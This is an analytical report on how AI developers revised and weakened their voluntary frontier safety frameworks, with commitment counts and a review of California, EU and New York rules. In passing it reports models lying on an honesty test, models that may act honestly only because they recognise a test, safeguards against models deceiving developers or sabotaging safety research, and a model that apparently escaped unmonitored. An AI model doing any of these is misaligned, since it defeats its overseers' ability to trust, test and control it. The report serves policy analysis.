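This promise was weak from the start, partly because it tolerated so much lying and partly because the test had little to do with the danger. xAI adopted the limit to reduce the risk of people losing control of an AI system, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published that September, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model that lies in an advertisement at a user's request may be easy to control, while one with harmful goals might behave honestly because it recognises the test. xAI acknowledged in the framework that models may act differently when they can tell they are being tested.

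The limit should also have been easy to keep. xAI already instructed its models not to deceive users, and it could have trained them further if they failed to meet the limit, so *C* was small in the earlier model. Yet a numerical condition for release looks stricter than the wording in most frameworks, so xAI could expect some credit for it.

xAI did not keep the promise even so. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a MASK score of 71.9%, and justified this by saying that the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models do. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that xAI had stated the limit without any exception for particular uses.

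A week is too short for changed circumstances to explain this. Honest optimism is also unlikely, since xAI could have tested the model before publishing the limit. xAI may have meant the limit only for general chatbots and worded it carelessly, but when it revised the framework in December, it kept the limit without adding the one-sentence exception that would have fixed the wording.

Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. A result that close means little, because on a test of 1,000 questions, a model that really lied 51% of the time would have about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 50%. xAI had not required any margin for this kind of error.

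In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) replaced the MASK limit with "systemic risk acceptance criteria". Under these criteria, it will develop or release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a margin for safety. It also dropped the limit of 1 in 20 on dangerous questions. The company refers to "risk tiers" but does not define them.

The old limit applied only to deployment, while the new rule also covers development. The new rule could also stop a model that rarely lies but is dangerous for other reasons. But as with Google's AI research threshold, removing the number makes a breach harder to prove. If a new model lied on 60% of questions, xAI could now decide that this was acceptable.

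xAI may have had innocent reasons for the change. It took some of its new terminology from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, also shows that the company had begun using a modified version of MASK, so the old number may no longer have meant the same thing, though xAI could then have set a new one.

### Meta's rule for high-risk models

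Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, sorted models into three risk levels: moderate, high and critical. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced it in April 2026 and keeps the levels but changes what Meta must do at the upper two.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations", if these reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
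| Critical | "Stop development" if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "Develop with Mitigations", if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

Meta stated the change at the High level plainly in its change log, as quoted by Zhu: "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'"

The old rule also required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate, after which the company could presumably release the model, so the rule was less absolute than it sounds. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a summary of the 2025 version on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the commitment as a duty to mitigate the danger before external release. Still, the default has changed from holding back a model rated High to releasing it once Meta considers the safeguards good enough.

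How much this matters depends on Meta's conditions for release. For chemical and biological dangers, Meta requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attacks. For cyberattacks, it first tests the model on simple hacking puzzles, with ten tries at each. If the model solves at least 75% in any category, Meta treats it as High, and will not release it, until it has tested the model on harder tasks.

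Meta also gives an example of a sufficient result: on a biological weapons test called BioTIER, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks. A model could therefore meet this condition while giving unsafe answers to 60% of attackers' questions. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may demand more where the risk is greater. xAI's former limit of 1 in 20 looks stricter, although the companies used different tests.

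Meta's chief AI officer and a subordinate, the director of alignment and risk, rate each model and decide whether to release it. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) identifies the chief AI officer as Alexandr Wang, who also runs the group that built Meta's newest model, Muse Spark. Wang is therefore responsible both for building the models and for deciding whether they are safe.

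Meta wrote in 2025 that if it could not mitigate a risk at the Critical level, "we will stop development". The new framework is less direct. Its table of measures allows development to continue if the risk is "within acceptable levels", but the text below the table is stricter and requires safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta would still have to stop if it could not meet that stricter condition. Meta also widened the Critical level to include models that could contribute to a catastrophe while still in development.

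Meta announced the new framework on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark. If Meta had rated Muse Spark as High before adding safeguards, the old rule could have delayed the launch. Meta did not give that rating in the announcement. An underbidder would relax the rule at this moment, but a change in Meta's business could also explain the decision. Meta had previously released open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, so a flat rule against releasing dangerous ones made sense. Muse Spark is closed, so Meta can filter and monitor its use. But Meta did not offer this explanation in the announcement, and the new rule also covers open releases.

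By Zhu's count, the revision also added 57 commitments and strengthened 13, while weakening 11. Meta promised to publish a report on each new frontier model it releases, including its reasons for releasing it and any known problems with the tests. It also promised to publish a description of how its models should behave and to test whether they follow it. Meta added loss of control to the dangers the framework covers. Most of these commitments require testing or reporting, which usually costs a company much less than holding back a finished model.

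### Edits under an unchanged label

Meta was less open about an earlier change. By 28 March 2025, it had replaced its first framework with an altered file that was still called version 1.1. Meta had deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covered. Zhu reads the edit as excluding models that only matched the frontier, so that the framework covered only those that exceeded it.

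Suppose a rival releases a model that can help amateurs make pathogens, and Meta finishes an equally capable one a few months later. The original version of Meta's framework requires the company to assess its model and hold it back if the risk is high, but the altered version does not apply to that model. The change also made the framework's scope narrower than the Seoul pledge's.

Meta also edited its rule against releasing high-risk models. The rule had applied to models that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome". After the edit, it applied to models that helped with "a threat scenario", meaning one of the routes to catastrophe that Meta had identified. The change could make the rule stricter, because Meta would no longer have to connect a model's help to the final disaster. It could also make the rule looser, because help along a route Meta had not identified would not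 count.

These are the only two differences Zhu considers material among the nine files that developers replaced without changing the label. Most of the others were changes to things like spelling, links or broken characters. xAI replaced its August 2025 framework after two days to remove "AISI", an abbreviation used for government AI safety institutes, from the organisations that had helped it choose which biological topics to block. The edit changed no commitment, but the framework no longer implied that xAI had drawn on such an institute's expertise.

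### What an outside reader could learn

A biosecurity official checking in July 2026 whether either company had loosened its rules could learn within minutes from Meta's change log that Meta no longer had a "do not release" rule, and she could object. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the framework as "more rigorous" and says it "strengthens how we make deployment decisions", but does not mention the old rule.

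The change log is also incomplete. Zhu found 81 material changes in Meta's revision and judged that the company's own account identified 27, referred vaguely to 20 and left out 34. Meta published no account of the March 2025 edit, so a reader could discover it only by comparing saved copies of the two versions. Zhu got both from the Internet Archive.

To learn the same about xAI, a reader would have to compare five texts herself. Zhu found 88 material changes across the four revisions, and xAI explained none of them. Some of the evidence was still available, as Zhu could download the second draft and the December framework from xAI.

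xAI's silence does not look like an attempt to hide only the bad news. By Zhu's count, 45 of the 88 changes strengthened a commitment or added one, and a company trying to profit from a reputation for caution would have advertised those. xAI may have expected few people to read its framework. In that case it had little trust to gain from strict promises, and little to lose by weakening them.

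## What the revisions have in common and where they differ

xAI and Meta revised their frameworks with very different degrees of openness, but each relaxed a firm limit while adding other commitments. Zhu published the first systematic count of such changes in September 2026. His results show that most developers loosened more of their existing commitments than they tightened. They say less about why.

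### How Zhu counted

Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers that had published a framework, along with each company's own account of its revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version, which gave him 19 pairs of consecutive versions. He traced twelve of these pairs commitment by commitment.

Five of the seven pairs he left out of the main count were Anthropic revisions published with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every change. The totals therefore omit some revisions that matter here, including the one in May 2025 that narrowed Anthropic's security standard.

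Zhu counted a change to a commitment as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Rewording that left a commitment equally strong did not count. A commitment counted as moved if it remained only in a companion document or a list of recommendations. There were 710 entries in total, including new and unchanged commitments.

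Zhu next asked what someone reading only the company's account would learn about each material change. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader learns that the schedule changed but not that the discussions would be less frequent. Zhu's strict standard treats this change as unidentified, while his lenient standard accepts the vague mention.

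Anthropic's account of version 3.0 fails both standards on another point. It does not mention that the company dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### What the counts show

Companies materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or moved 230 of them (75%). The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is excluded, so the result doesn't depend on a single company.

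Companies weakened about 43% of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions, strengthened 14% and left the rest materially unchanged. The weakened commitments therefore make up about three-quarters of those that changed, not three-quarters of the total. Some commitments appear more than once in these figures because xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each contributed several revisions.

The 75% also leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. A third of these came from Meta's 2026 revision.

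| Developer | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not identified (strict) | Not identified (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% | 27% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
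| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |
| **All** | **12** | **230** | **77** | **173** | **64%** | **30%** |

The "strengthened" column adds up to 77 instead of 76 because Zhu's breakdown by revision includes one Google change that his total of 306 omits.

The last two columns cover the 392 changes, including additions, in revisions for which the company published an account. Companies failed to identify 64% of these under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. They described about a third of the changes clearly, mentioned another third vaguely and left out the rest. These percentages exclude xAI's 88 changes because the company explained none of its revisions. Counting them as unidentified would raise the two rates to 71% and 43%.

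Longer explanations did not reliably identify more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words but did not identify 58 of 86 changes under the strict standard. Google's changelog for version 3.1 had 358 words, arranged as six items, and missed 48% of changes under the same standard, the lowest share among the eight revisions. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to miss less, though eight revisions are too few to establish a trend.

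Zhu also traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, one of those that came with a redline. The redline marked all five material changes, whereas the changelog and version history alone would have left two unidentified under the strict standard. But a redline also marks trivial edits, and readers must still judge which changes matter and whether they strengthen a commitment.

Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account, although one of those seven contained only two strengthenings and three others had four each.

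Under the lenient standard, however, the gap almost disappears, with companies leaving out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. But they described weakenings vaguely more often than strengthenings. An underbidder would have reason to write this way, but so would an honest company that had loosened twenty related requirements and summarised them in one line. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

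### How reliable the counts are

Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. He wrote the rules, and a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, helped apply them to all 710 entries. Zhu then checked 244 entries individually. He accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and changing one of those.

To test the results, he had the model repeat the exercise three times without seeing the earlier answers. He re-examined the 249 entries where any run's answer differed from his, and had fresh copies of the model classify them again. He also gave a sample of fifty entries to two other Claude models.

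Those two models agreed closely with Zhu about which way commitments had moved, scoring 0.92 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They agreed much less about whether a company's account had identified a change. Their score there was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a mention was clear or vague, a distinction on which the strict standard depends.

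Even so, the two models' overall strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because he decided that companies had at least hinted at many changes he had first considered missing. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

Using Claude creates a possible conflict of interest, since Anthropic's revisions account for 117 of the 306 changes to existing commitments. However, 88% of Anthropic's changes count as weakenings, a higher share than for any developer except OpenAI, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Models from the same family could still make the same mistakes, and a second human coder would be a better check.

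Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if a company made part of it stronger and another part weaker, which raises the share counted as weakened. Leaving out the 54 mixed cases lowers that share from 75% to 70%, so the rule explains only a little of the pattern.

A bigger limitation is that every commitment counts equally. Microsoft's move to less frequent discussions and Anthropic's change to its promise to pause each count as one weakening, though the first meant a few fewer meetings and keeping the promise could have cost Anthropic months of revenue.

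### How strong the frameworks were

A company can weaken many commitments and still have a stricter framework than a rival that never promised much. The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* helps compare companies' frameworks because it scored the strength of all twelve.

The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which were based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, and another is whether outsiders audit it. Firm promises received more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

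Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, the Emirati company G42 at 24%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20%, xAI at 16%, Naver at 10% and Cohere at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI, which conducted the study, had helped G42 write its framework, and this may have influenced G42's score.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. The other industries took decades to develop their practices. But some gaps make promises hard to enforce in any industry. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.

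Weakenings made up a larger share of changes to existing commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the strongest frameworks, than at other companies. This may be partly because a company with many firm promises has more to loosen, and partly because of the winner's curse. A high rate of weakening is therefore weak evidence that a company was less sincere than one that had promised little.

The study also compared successive versions of xAI's and Google's frameworks and found that weaker wording had lowered their scores in areas such as outside testing and the definition of thresholds. The researchers accepted that the companies might have learned that their original commitments were badly designed, or might have kept stronger practices internally than they described in public. They suggested that a published record of changes and the reasons for them would help outsiders tell adaptation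 from weakening.

They cited Anthropic's version 3.0 as evidence that a company can explain itself, but Zhu's results for the same revision show that an explanation can still leave readers poorly informed.

### Applying the five tests

If companies underbid deliberately, their commitments should weaken just as they become hard to keep. Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard fits this best, because it came eight days before the company released the first model the standard covered. Google's removal of the 2x example from its AI research threshold fits worst, because more than a year later the company still reported no significant overall acceleration. xAI's timing is suggestive but less clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the limits on hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, and xAI omitted those limits from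 the final version a month later. But the limits were only examples, and the draft did not cover Grok 4. For all three companies, a late change is only modest evidence of underbidding.

The changes in Anthropic's version 3.0 fit underbidding best, because the company dropped its general duty to pause and its hardest security standard and mostly added reports and goals. Google's version 3.1 fits worst, because Google raised its security standard at its own expense and strengthened more commitments than it weakened. The overall 75% does not establish whether the companies underbid, because of the winner's curse and because nobody has estimated what each of the 536 commitments would cost to keep.

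Evidence about what companies expected is scarce. OpenAI's pledge of computing power fits underbidding best, because the company knew how much it was promising and, according to Fortune's sources, never came close to providing it. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards fit worst, because the company built them in advance and applied them before it was sure its model required them. As Gallagher recalls, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Company leaders may have foreseen this too, without planning it.

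A company that underbids would likely use its firmest language for conditions that seem unlikely to arise. OpenAI's 2025 framework fits this pattern best, because it required a halt at the distant Critical level but only "sufficiently" low risk at the nearer High level. xAI's limit on lying fits it worst, because xAI set a firm number for something it could measure at every release, then exceeded it within a week. Across the industry, the evidence is mixed. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria in the December study, perhaps because they expected less pressure to carry out what they wrote. But most frameworks used vague language about pausing, although a pause was one of the more remote possibilities. Nobody has systematically compared the language companies use for near and distant dangers of similar severity.

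The last test is whether a company plays down a weakening and keeps the credit for its original promise. Google's version 3.0 fits this pattern best. By Zhu's strict standard, Google's announcement clearly identified none of its 17 weakenings but three of its seven strengthenings. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause fits the pattern least, because the company announced it openly, offered substitutes and said when a duty to delay would return. Anthropic was less direct when it dropped an earlier promise to define ASL-4 in time. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the main version history did not explicitly mention this change, although a redline linked on the same page covered it.

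A company may keep most of the benefit even if it announces the change openly. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reported that Anthropic led five of the six areas in the Future of Life Institute's index that July, five months after the company dropped the promise. The index compares companies with one another, so Anthropic could remain first while its own promises became weaker.

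The companies also kept the White House's trust after the revisions, since five of the six that signed its September pledge had already revised their frameworks.

### Which explanation fits which company

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards suggest honest optimism. Its decision to drop its promise to pause is harder to explain. Anthropic says governments did not give the help it had hoped for, which would mean both honest optimism and changed circumstances. But it dropped the promise before its rivals had forced it to choose between keeping and breaking it. The company may have realized that it would break the promise, or it may never have expected to keep it.

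OpenAI's costly pause over Astra is evidence against underbidding, though weaker evidence than it would have been without the Hugging Face break-in. The company's failure to monitor the model that escaped is consistent with honest optimism. The computing pledge looks more like underbidding, but the evidence comes mainly from anonymous sources and the deadline has not passed.

Underbidding explains less of Google DeepMind's record than of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because Google never promised to stop as firmly as they did. Neither honest optimism nor changed circumstances explains the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro well, because publishing it would have taken little effort.

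**Meta.** Meta's move from open-weight models to a closed one is a change in circumstances that could explain why it relaxed its rule against releasing high-risk models, although Meta did not give this reason. The move does not explain the quiet edit in March 2025, which came before it.

Microsoft gave an outside reason for holding its discussions less often, writing in its changelog that it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". The EU's code of practice requires companies to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, half as often as Microsoft had promised. Changed circumstances therefore seem a plausible explanation for the revision, though the legal minimum did not prevent Microsoft from doing more.

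None of the three explanations fits xAI well, since it neither advertised its improvements nor kept to its limit on lying for more than a week. xAI may have written its framework mainly because the Seoul pledge required one, without thinking much about whether it would follow it. The signatories that never published a framework may have been similarly indifferent. Unlike underbidding, indifference doesn't require a plan to break the promise, but it leaves the public with equally little protection.

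### What the comparison with procurement cannot show

Guasch had data on more than 1,000 concessions, so he could calculate how often governments and companies renegotiated them and compare industries. There is no similar base rate for voluntary safety codes. Zhu acknowledges that he has no comparison group, so he cannot say whether his figures are high compared with other industries.

The nearest precedent Rost found for his collection was a study of more than a million privacy policies, but it did not compare changes to the policies with the companies' own accounts of those changes. Rost compared voluntary AI commitments with five other arrangements, including the regulation of medical devices. He rated the institutions on qualities such as accountability, not on how often they loosened their rules, and he could not separate the effects of weak institutions from those of more capable AI.

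The missing base rate matters because most weakened promises could have been honest ones, even if companies weaken nearly all their lowball bids. Suppose companies make 100 safety promises, 20 of which are deliberate lowball bids, and later weaken 18 of those 20. If they also weaken 60% of the 80 honest promises, or 48, then only 18 of the 66 weakened promises (27%) were lowball bids.

If companies weaken only 20% of their honest promises, the chance is 53% (18 out of 34). The same revision is much stronger evidence of underbidding in this second case than in the first. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without knowing how often honest companies loosen comparable codes.

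The number of companies is also small. Zhu's twelve pairs, half of them from Anthropic and xAI, cover seven developers, while the Vermont study had 312 projects. AI developers also copy and react to one another's policies, so a dozen revisions provide less evidence than a dozen independent decisions would.

Researchers also cannot compare promises made under competition with promises made without it, the way Guasch did with concessions, because the leading developers were already competing when they wrote their first frameworks. The data also leave out developers that made no promises, so they cannot show how often a company honestly assessed what a commitment would require and decided not to make one.

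The most serious gap in the evidence is what companies believed when they made their commitments. Vermont's contractors had to price every item, and those prices gave some indication of which quantities they expected to grow. Safety frameworks contain no such prices. Anthropic's account of its early expectations comes from 2026, after it had decided to drop the promise, and the other developers have published even less.

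## Laws and government contracts that govern revisions

For most of the time that companies were revising their safety frameworks, no law required them to explain the changes. California and the European Union now require explanations, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. The US government also has influence as a customer, which it used in 2026 to seek more testing in one case and fewer restrictions in another.

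### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a company it covers to publish a framework addressing ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds and when it updates the framework. The company must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

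The company does not need anyone's approval, and the law does not say what makes a justification good enough. On a literal reading, a change can also take effect before the public hears of it. Suppose Larch, the developer in the earlier examples, decides on 1 March that its filter only has to hold off experts for three days, and releases its model on 2 March. It can publish the new rule and its reasons on 31 March, four weeks after the release.

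Zhu also points out that the law lets a company explain why it revised its commitments without identifying each one it loosened. He found that unannounced changes were no less common after the law took effect.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether the company is following its framework. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This would protect an honest optimist like Beech if its optimism was reasonable. But the exemption covers only statements, so a company that fails to follow its framework can be fined even if it was sincere.

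The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a large developer's plans. A public finding that a developer broke its word might matter more. The law makes such a finding more likely by protecting employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general.

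California State Assembly staff called an earlier draft of the bill "light-touch". Even that draft would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, which the final law does not.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation of a breach came about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it did so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

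The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards its framework requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods, and that Codex lacked this. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

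Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on proxies.

The dispute exposes a gap in SB 53. OpenAI explained in a separate document how it read its framework, but it did not change the framework's text, so it did not have to publish a justification within thirty days. This holds whether its reading is right and it complied, or its reading is wrong and it could face a fine for breaking the framework. A developer may therefore find it easier to reinterpret a commitment than to revise it. Google also reinterpreted a commitment when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental.

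The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. It does not appear to have brought a case over the release by early December 2026.

### The EU Code of Practice and New York's RAISE Act

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it has to show compliance in other ways.

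Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. According to Zhu, they must also attach a changelog to each update, stating how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can compare the old and new texts even if the changelog is vague. The public may see less, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

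Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers are four months old, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in October (MultiState, 2025). She signed it in December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Under the agreed terms, developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

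| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | August 2026 | January 2027 |
| When a framework changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Write a changelog and send the update to the AI Office within five business days | Close to California's rule |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |
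| Limits on what the framework says | Must cover ten topics | Must define acceptable risk, and the company must stay within it | Close to California's rule |

### What the laws leave to the companies

None of these laws specifies how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that publishes its reasons can therefore replace a promise to pause with a promise to explain why it is going ahead, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

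The EU code comes closer to fixing the content of a promise. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, so it cannot remove the duty to hold back a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. But the company itself defines "acceptable" and can change the definition.

The original RAISE Act would have gone furthest, by barring a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own framework said. The amendments removed that ban.

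SB 53 imposes some duties that a company cannot remove by revising its own policies. For example, a company must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, including a summary of the risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved. The law counts a model as released once third parties can use it, unless they are given access mainly to develop or evaluate it. If the law had applied in March 2025, Google would have struggled to delay the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card by calling the model experimental, because the public was already using it.

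Detailed requirements could also become a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller ones, a critic told Fortune (2026), because companies need staff, monitoring technology and review committees to meet them. This objection is weaker against California's SB 53, which exempts companies below its $500 million revenue threshold from most of its requirements.

### How enforcement can reward smaller promises

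Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor. He said a company only has to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and not violate it, and can change the plan as needed. A company that promises less can meet this standard more easily.

Suppose Larch promises to test its models every three months, while a rival promises to test "regularly". If Larch finishes one round three days late, as Anthropic once did, it has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million. The rival could test only once a year and would probably still comply. Larch's lawyers would therefore have good reason to suggest replacing "every three months" with "regularly" in the next version.

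The law also does little to deter a deliberate underbidder. In the earlier model, a fine raises *K*, the cost of breaking a promise, but only while the promise is still in the text. Alder can avoid the fine by revising the promise before breaking it and publishing a justification. The fine falls on companies that broke a promise by accident or noticed too late that they could not keep it. A developer that takes its promises seriously may respond by making fewer of them.

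The clearest sign of this effect is Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework less often, in line with the EU's minimum frequency for assessments. xAI may be another example. It replaced a numerical limit on lying with looser criteria worded like the EU code's, but it had already exceeded that limit, so the law may have influenced only the wording of the new criteria.

There is no sign yet of a general retreat across the industry since SB 53 took effect. In the revisions Zhu traced, 78% of changes to existing commitments before the law took effect weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. With so few revisions, the difference could easily be due to chance. The figures also exclude promises that companies decided not to make.

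Companies can limit their legal exposure by keeping the framework they write for the law separate from their voluntary commitments. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. If a court treated only the compliance document as the framework that SB 53 covers, California could not fine Anthropic simply for failing to follow its scaling policy. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would still apply to what the company says about managing catastrophic risk.

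Anthropic's compliance document is harder to check than its voluntary scaling policy, whose versions readers can compare. Zhu found that the compliance document's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosts it. Readers therefore have to rely on Anthropic's description of what changed.

But Anthropic also commits in the compliance document to publishing a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update, which is more than SB 53 requires. When it revised the scaling policy in February, it moved its security audit commitments to the same document. Zhu groups such moves with weakenings, but this one may have strengthened the commitments, since the state can enforce them. However, Anthropic's account of the revision did not connect the two documents, so a reader might have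 thought Anthropic had dropped the commitments.

Keeping the documents separate can also protect ambitious promises, since a company may be more willing to announce a goal it could miss if missing it does not lead to a fine. However, the most ambitious promises are then the hardest to enforce.

### Voluntary testing and federal contracts

A government can also influence companies through what it buys. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered". The order states that it does not authorise a licensing system.

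The order became weaker before Trump signed it. The White House cancelled a planned signing ceremony after technology leaders objected, and the version he signed twelve days later had an access period of 30 days instead of 90. OpenAI soon said it would take part.

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, expects federal contracts to make the testing close to compulsory. An agency could score bidders higher if their models had been through the testing, and later refuse to buy from those whose models had not. FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud services, similarly began as guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and eventually became law. Contractors could also pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so it could apply to a developer that had never signed a federal contract.

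A contract would remedy one of the main weaknesses of a voluntary commitment, because the developer would owe something definite to a customer that could stop paying. But the public might not be able to tell what the developer owed, because the benchmark and the threshold for calling a model covered are both classified. Tillipman also reports that officials told CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, so the halt was either partial or brief.

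Governments can also renegotiate. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it had revised its 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the new administration's AI policy. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the programme at the same time.

### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

In early 2026 the Pentagon, the buyer, asked its supplier to loosen the terms. This does not fit the comparison with procurement, which assumes that the buyer wants as little risk as possible and that the supplier later asks the buyer to accept more.

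Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company says its Pentagon contracts had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). On 27 February the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic sued, and by June a court had temporarily blocked both measures.

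The Pentagon depended on Anthropic, which in standard accounts of lock-in would force it to give way, but the government had powers that an ordinary customer lacks. It could threaten both to exclude the company and to keep its product. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

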